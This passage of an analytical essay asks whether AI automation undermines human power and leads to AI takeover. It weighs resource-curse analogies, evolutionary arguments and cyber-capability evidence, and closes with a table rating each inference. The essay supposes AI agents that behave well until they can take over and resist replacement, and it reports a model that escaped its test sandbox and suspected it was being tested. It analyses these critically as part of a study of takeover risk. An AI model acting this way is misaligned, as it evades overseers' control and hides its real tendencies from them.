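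For AI, the biggest gap is in the evidence about democracies. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes existing democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and a few find that the effect depends on wealth and institutions. The research is therefore fairly good evidence that a dictator with an independent income is harder to remove, but much weaker evidence that citizens who already have a vote will lose their influence when the state stops needing their taxes.

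### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply this research to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that states and companies invest in people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. Once AI does the work, spending on schools, roads or health would no longer produce a return, and states and companies would stop paying for it. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the *intelligence curse*.

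They use this reasoning to answer the idea that some jobs will always need a human. Parents may well prefer human teachers, they say, but that preference won't keep those teachers employed if nobody has a reason to fund schools. The same goes for any service that depends on ordinary people having money to spend.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than that of oil. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells, serve in the army and staff the ministries, while AI and robots could do all of that. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI lasts and keeps improving.

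They find a precedent in the history of weapons. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, so power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. If machines did the fighting, having many willing soldiers would again matter little.

But their own examples show that other factors matter a lot too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has put the profits into a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy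 with an honest civil service when it found the oil.

One explanation for the contrast between the two autocracies, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, is that rulers who fear a revolt buy support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with AI, since surveillance could expose a revolt early and cheap drones could defeat it. If they are right, people would lose the leverage they get from being able to revolt as well as the leverage they get from their work. This makes the forecast worse, but it also makes the argument depend on who would win a conflict, not only on who does the work.

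The comparison with oil usually leaves out who receives the money. Until the change in the 1970s, private companies kept most of the oil money, and Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of a curse in that period. Private companies also receive most of the income from AI today. Drago and Laine expect governments to tax it, and suggest watching where state revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022, while oil supplies about 75% in Saudi Arabia. A large shift towards taxes on AI companies would show that a government depended less on its citizens for revenue and could neglect them, though Norway's example suggests it might not.

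Private control has its own dangers, because an AI company could become powerful enough to ignore governments. Oil companies had great influence in some poor countries before the 1970s, so even if oil had no effect on democracy then, ordinary people may have had little control over the money.

### From automation to natural selection

In a chart caption, Hendrycks describes automation as an indicator that natural selection favours AI over humans. Whether automation indicates this depends on what spreads and what declines when an employer replaces a person with an AI system.

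Suppose a company has 100 customer service desks, and people staff 90 of them while AI systems staff 10. A year later, people staff 60 and AI systems staff 40. AI's share has quadrupled and the human share has fallen by a third. If the population consists of *ways of doing a job*, this is selection, as it was when tractors replaced horse-drawn ploughs. But the 30 people who left are still alive and have as many children as before.

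A person's fitness would be how many descendants they have, and employment is a poor indicator of that. South Korea has low unemployment and a birth rate of about 0.75 children per woman, while Niger, one of the poorest countries, has a birth rate of about six. Losing a job may lead some couples to postpone a child, but people aren't bred for work, so their numbers don't rise and fall with the number of jobs. Farmers did breed horses for work, so the number of farm horses rose and fell with the number of horse-drawn ploughs, and automation was an indicator of the horses' falling fitness.

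In an appendix, Hendrycks also describes fitness in terms of how much energy an AI uses and how much space its information takes up. Automation increases AI's fitness in this sense because each worker replaced means more computing. Human fitness falls relative to AI's, but it falls in absolute terms only if AI takes energy or space that people were using. If a new solar farm powers a data centre, people still have as much energy as before. Under this definition too, the inference needs separate evidence, in this case about competition for resources.

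On a broader reading, human fitness would include the spread of human skills and habits, because Hendrycks applies Darwinian ideas to culture as well as genes. When an AI takes over translation, fewer people learn to translate, so that knowledge spreads less. This is a real loss, and it comes closest to making the caption true. But societies have abandoned thousands of crafts without people becoming fewer or less powerful.

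Automation is much better evidence of selection among AI systems. If companies use AI for more and more jobs, the systems that do those jobs well will spread, and developers will imitate them. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft building its newest browser on the same underlying technology as Google's more successful Chrome. This supports the evolutionary argument's claims about which AI systems become common, but not its claims about humans.

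### From a popular product to an attempt to seize power

Hendrycks expects several traits that sound threatening to spread among AI systems. A system may be hard to switch off because a company has built its daily operations around it, or because it persuades users that they need it. It may spread faster if it gains money and influence for its owner. An argument that such systems will eventually fight people depends on the assumption that systems that are hard to replace in business will also resist being replaced by other means.

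Internet Explorer, another of Hendrycks's browser examples, had about 95% of the market in the early 2000s. Some websites worked only with Internet Explorer, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. People switched to better browsers anyway, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Its position made it hard to abandon, but the program itself did nothing to defend that position. The example offers little reassurance about AI agents, which, unlike browsers, can make plans. But it shows that being entrenched and resisting replacement are different traits, so evidence of one isn't evidence of the other.

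Hendrycks partly agrees, noting that seeking power can reduce an agent's fitness when other agents compete with it. An AI obsessed with making paperclips would lose customers to AI systems without the obsession. But an agent might behave well until it gets a chance to take over. Customers would rarely see such a chance arise, so their choices would do little to select for or against this tendency.

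Popularity would then be very weak evidence that a model has this hidden tendency. Suppose 5% of AI models have it, and that it makes a model 20% more likely to become popular, perhaps because it goes along with greater persistence. About 6% of popular models would have the tendency, so unpopular models would warrant nearly as much concern.

### From skill to an attempt to seize power

Success in a test of cyberattacks shows that an AI system can do something useful in a conflict. We can conclude that it will start one only if we also assume that those who can seize power generally try.

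Armies are a good test of whether the ability to seize power predicts attempts to seize it, because nearly every government has an army that could overthrow it. There have been nearly 500 attempted coups around the world since 1950, heavily concentrated in a minority of countries, while the armies of Canada and Sweden, for example, attempted none. The difference has less to do with weapons, which Canadian soldiers also have, than with what officers want, what they think is legitimate and whether they expect others to follow them. A military coup requires an army, but ability is a poor guide to which armies will attempt one.

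The limited evidence on AI systems is similar. Claude Mythos 5.2 is better at finding software flaws than Mythos 5, but it went outside its test sandbox far less often, presumably because Anthropic trained against it. The comparison is less certain because the newer model suspected it was being tested.

A cyber test is better, though still incomplete, evidence about who would win a conflict. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin had a party, a secret police and an army that obeyed him. An AI that can break into a company's network has one means of gaining power, but the test doesn't show that anyone or anything would carry out its orders.

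### When one cause drives several trends

Evidence about different kinds of competition often points the same way at the same time, but one trend does not necessarily confirm another. For example, AI systems now complete longer tasks than they did in 2025 and break into networks that earlier models could not, while companies use them for more work.

General capability could explain AI's success in all of these kinds of competition. An AI system better at planning and programming can do more of an employee's work and also find more ways into a network. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI capability is high. If it is high, there is an 80% chance of large job losses and a 90% chance that AI can break into a well-defended network. If it is low, the chances are 20% and 10% respectively. The overall chance that AI can break into the network is 50%.

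Someone who learns that large job losses have occurred should think it 80% likely that capability is high, and 74% likely that AI can break into the network. So the job losses are evidence about the network, even though they didn't affect it. But if a government prevented the job losses by reserving jobs for people, the chance that AI could break in would still be 50%. Someone who already knew that capability was high would put the chance at 90%, with or without job losses.

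Employment figures are therefore useful evidence of an AI system's skills mainly when nobody has tested those skills directly. Once somebody has, citing the figures as further evidence counts the same capability twice. The figures are also not evidence of an AI system's aims. As a system becomes more capable, it may be able to do more in every contest, but its willingness to harm people could rise, fall or stay the same.

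In the table, support is *strong* if the bridging premise holds in nearly all relevant cases, *partial* if it holds under conditions one can identify in advance, and *weak* if it fails in the test case or if the evidence barely bears on it.

| Inference | Bridging premise | Test case | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a task better, so people earn less for it | Buyers want only the result and can cheaply check it | Chess players, farm horses | Partial |
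| Wages fall below subsistence, so people die | People have no other income and no way to obtain support | Horses, pensioners, the Bengal famine | Weak for people with property or votes, partial for those without |
| An authoritarian state no longer needs its people's taxes, so its rulers are harder to remove | Income from AI would work like income from oil | Oil states since 1980 | Partial |
| A democracy no longer needs its people's work, so they lose political power | Votes count only while governments need workers and taxpayers | Norway, pensioners | Weak |
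| AI takes over jobs, so the AI systems that do them well spread | Companies buy and copy what works | Web browsers | Strong |
| AI takes over jobs, so natural selection favours AI over humans | Fewer jobs mean fewer people | Horses, birth rates | Weak |
| A trait helps an AI product spread, so the product will try to seize power | Systems that are costly to replace will resist replacement | Internet Explorer | Weak |
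| An AI succeeds in a cyber test, so it will try to seize power | Those who can seize power generally try | Armies and coups | Weak |
| An AI succeeds in a cyber test, so it is more likely to win a conflict | It can also cope with active defenders and get its orders carried out | Stalin's rise to power | Partial |
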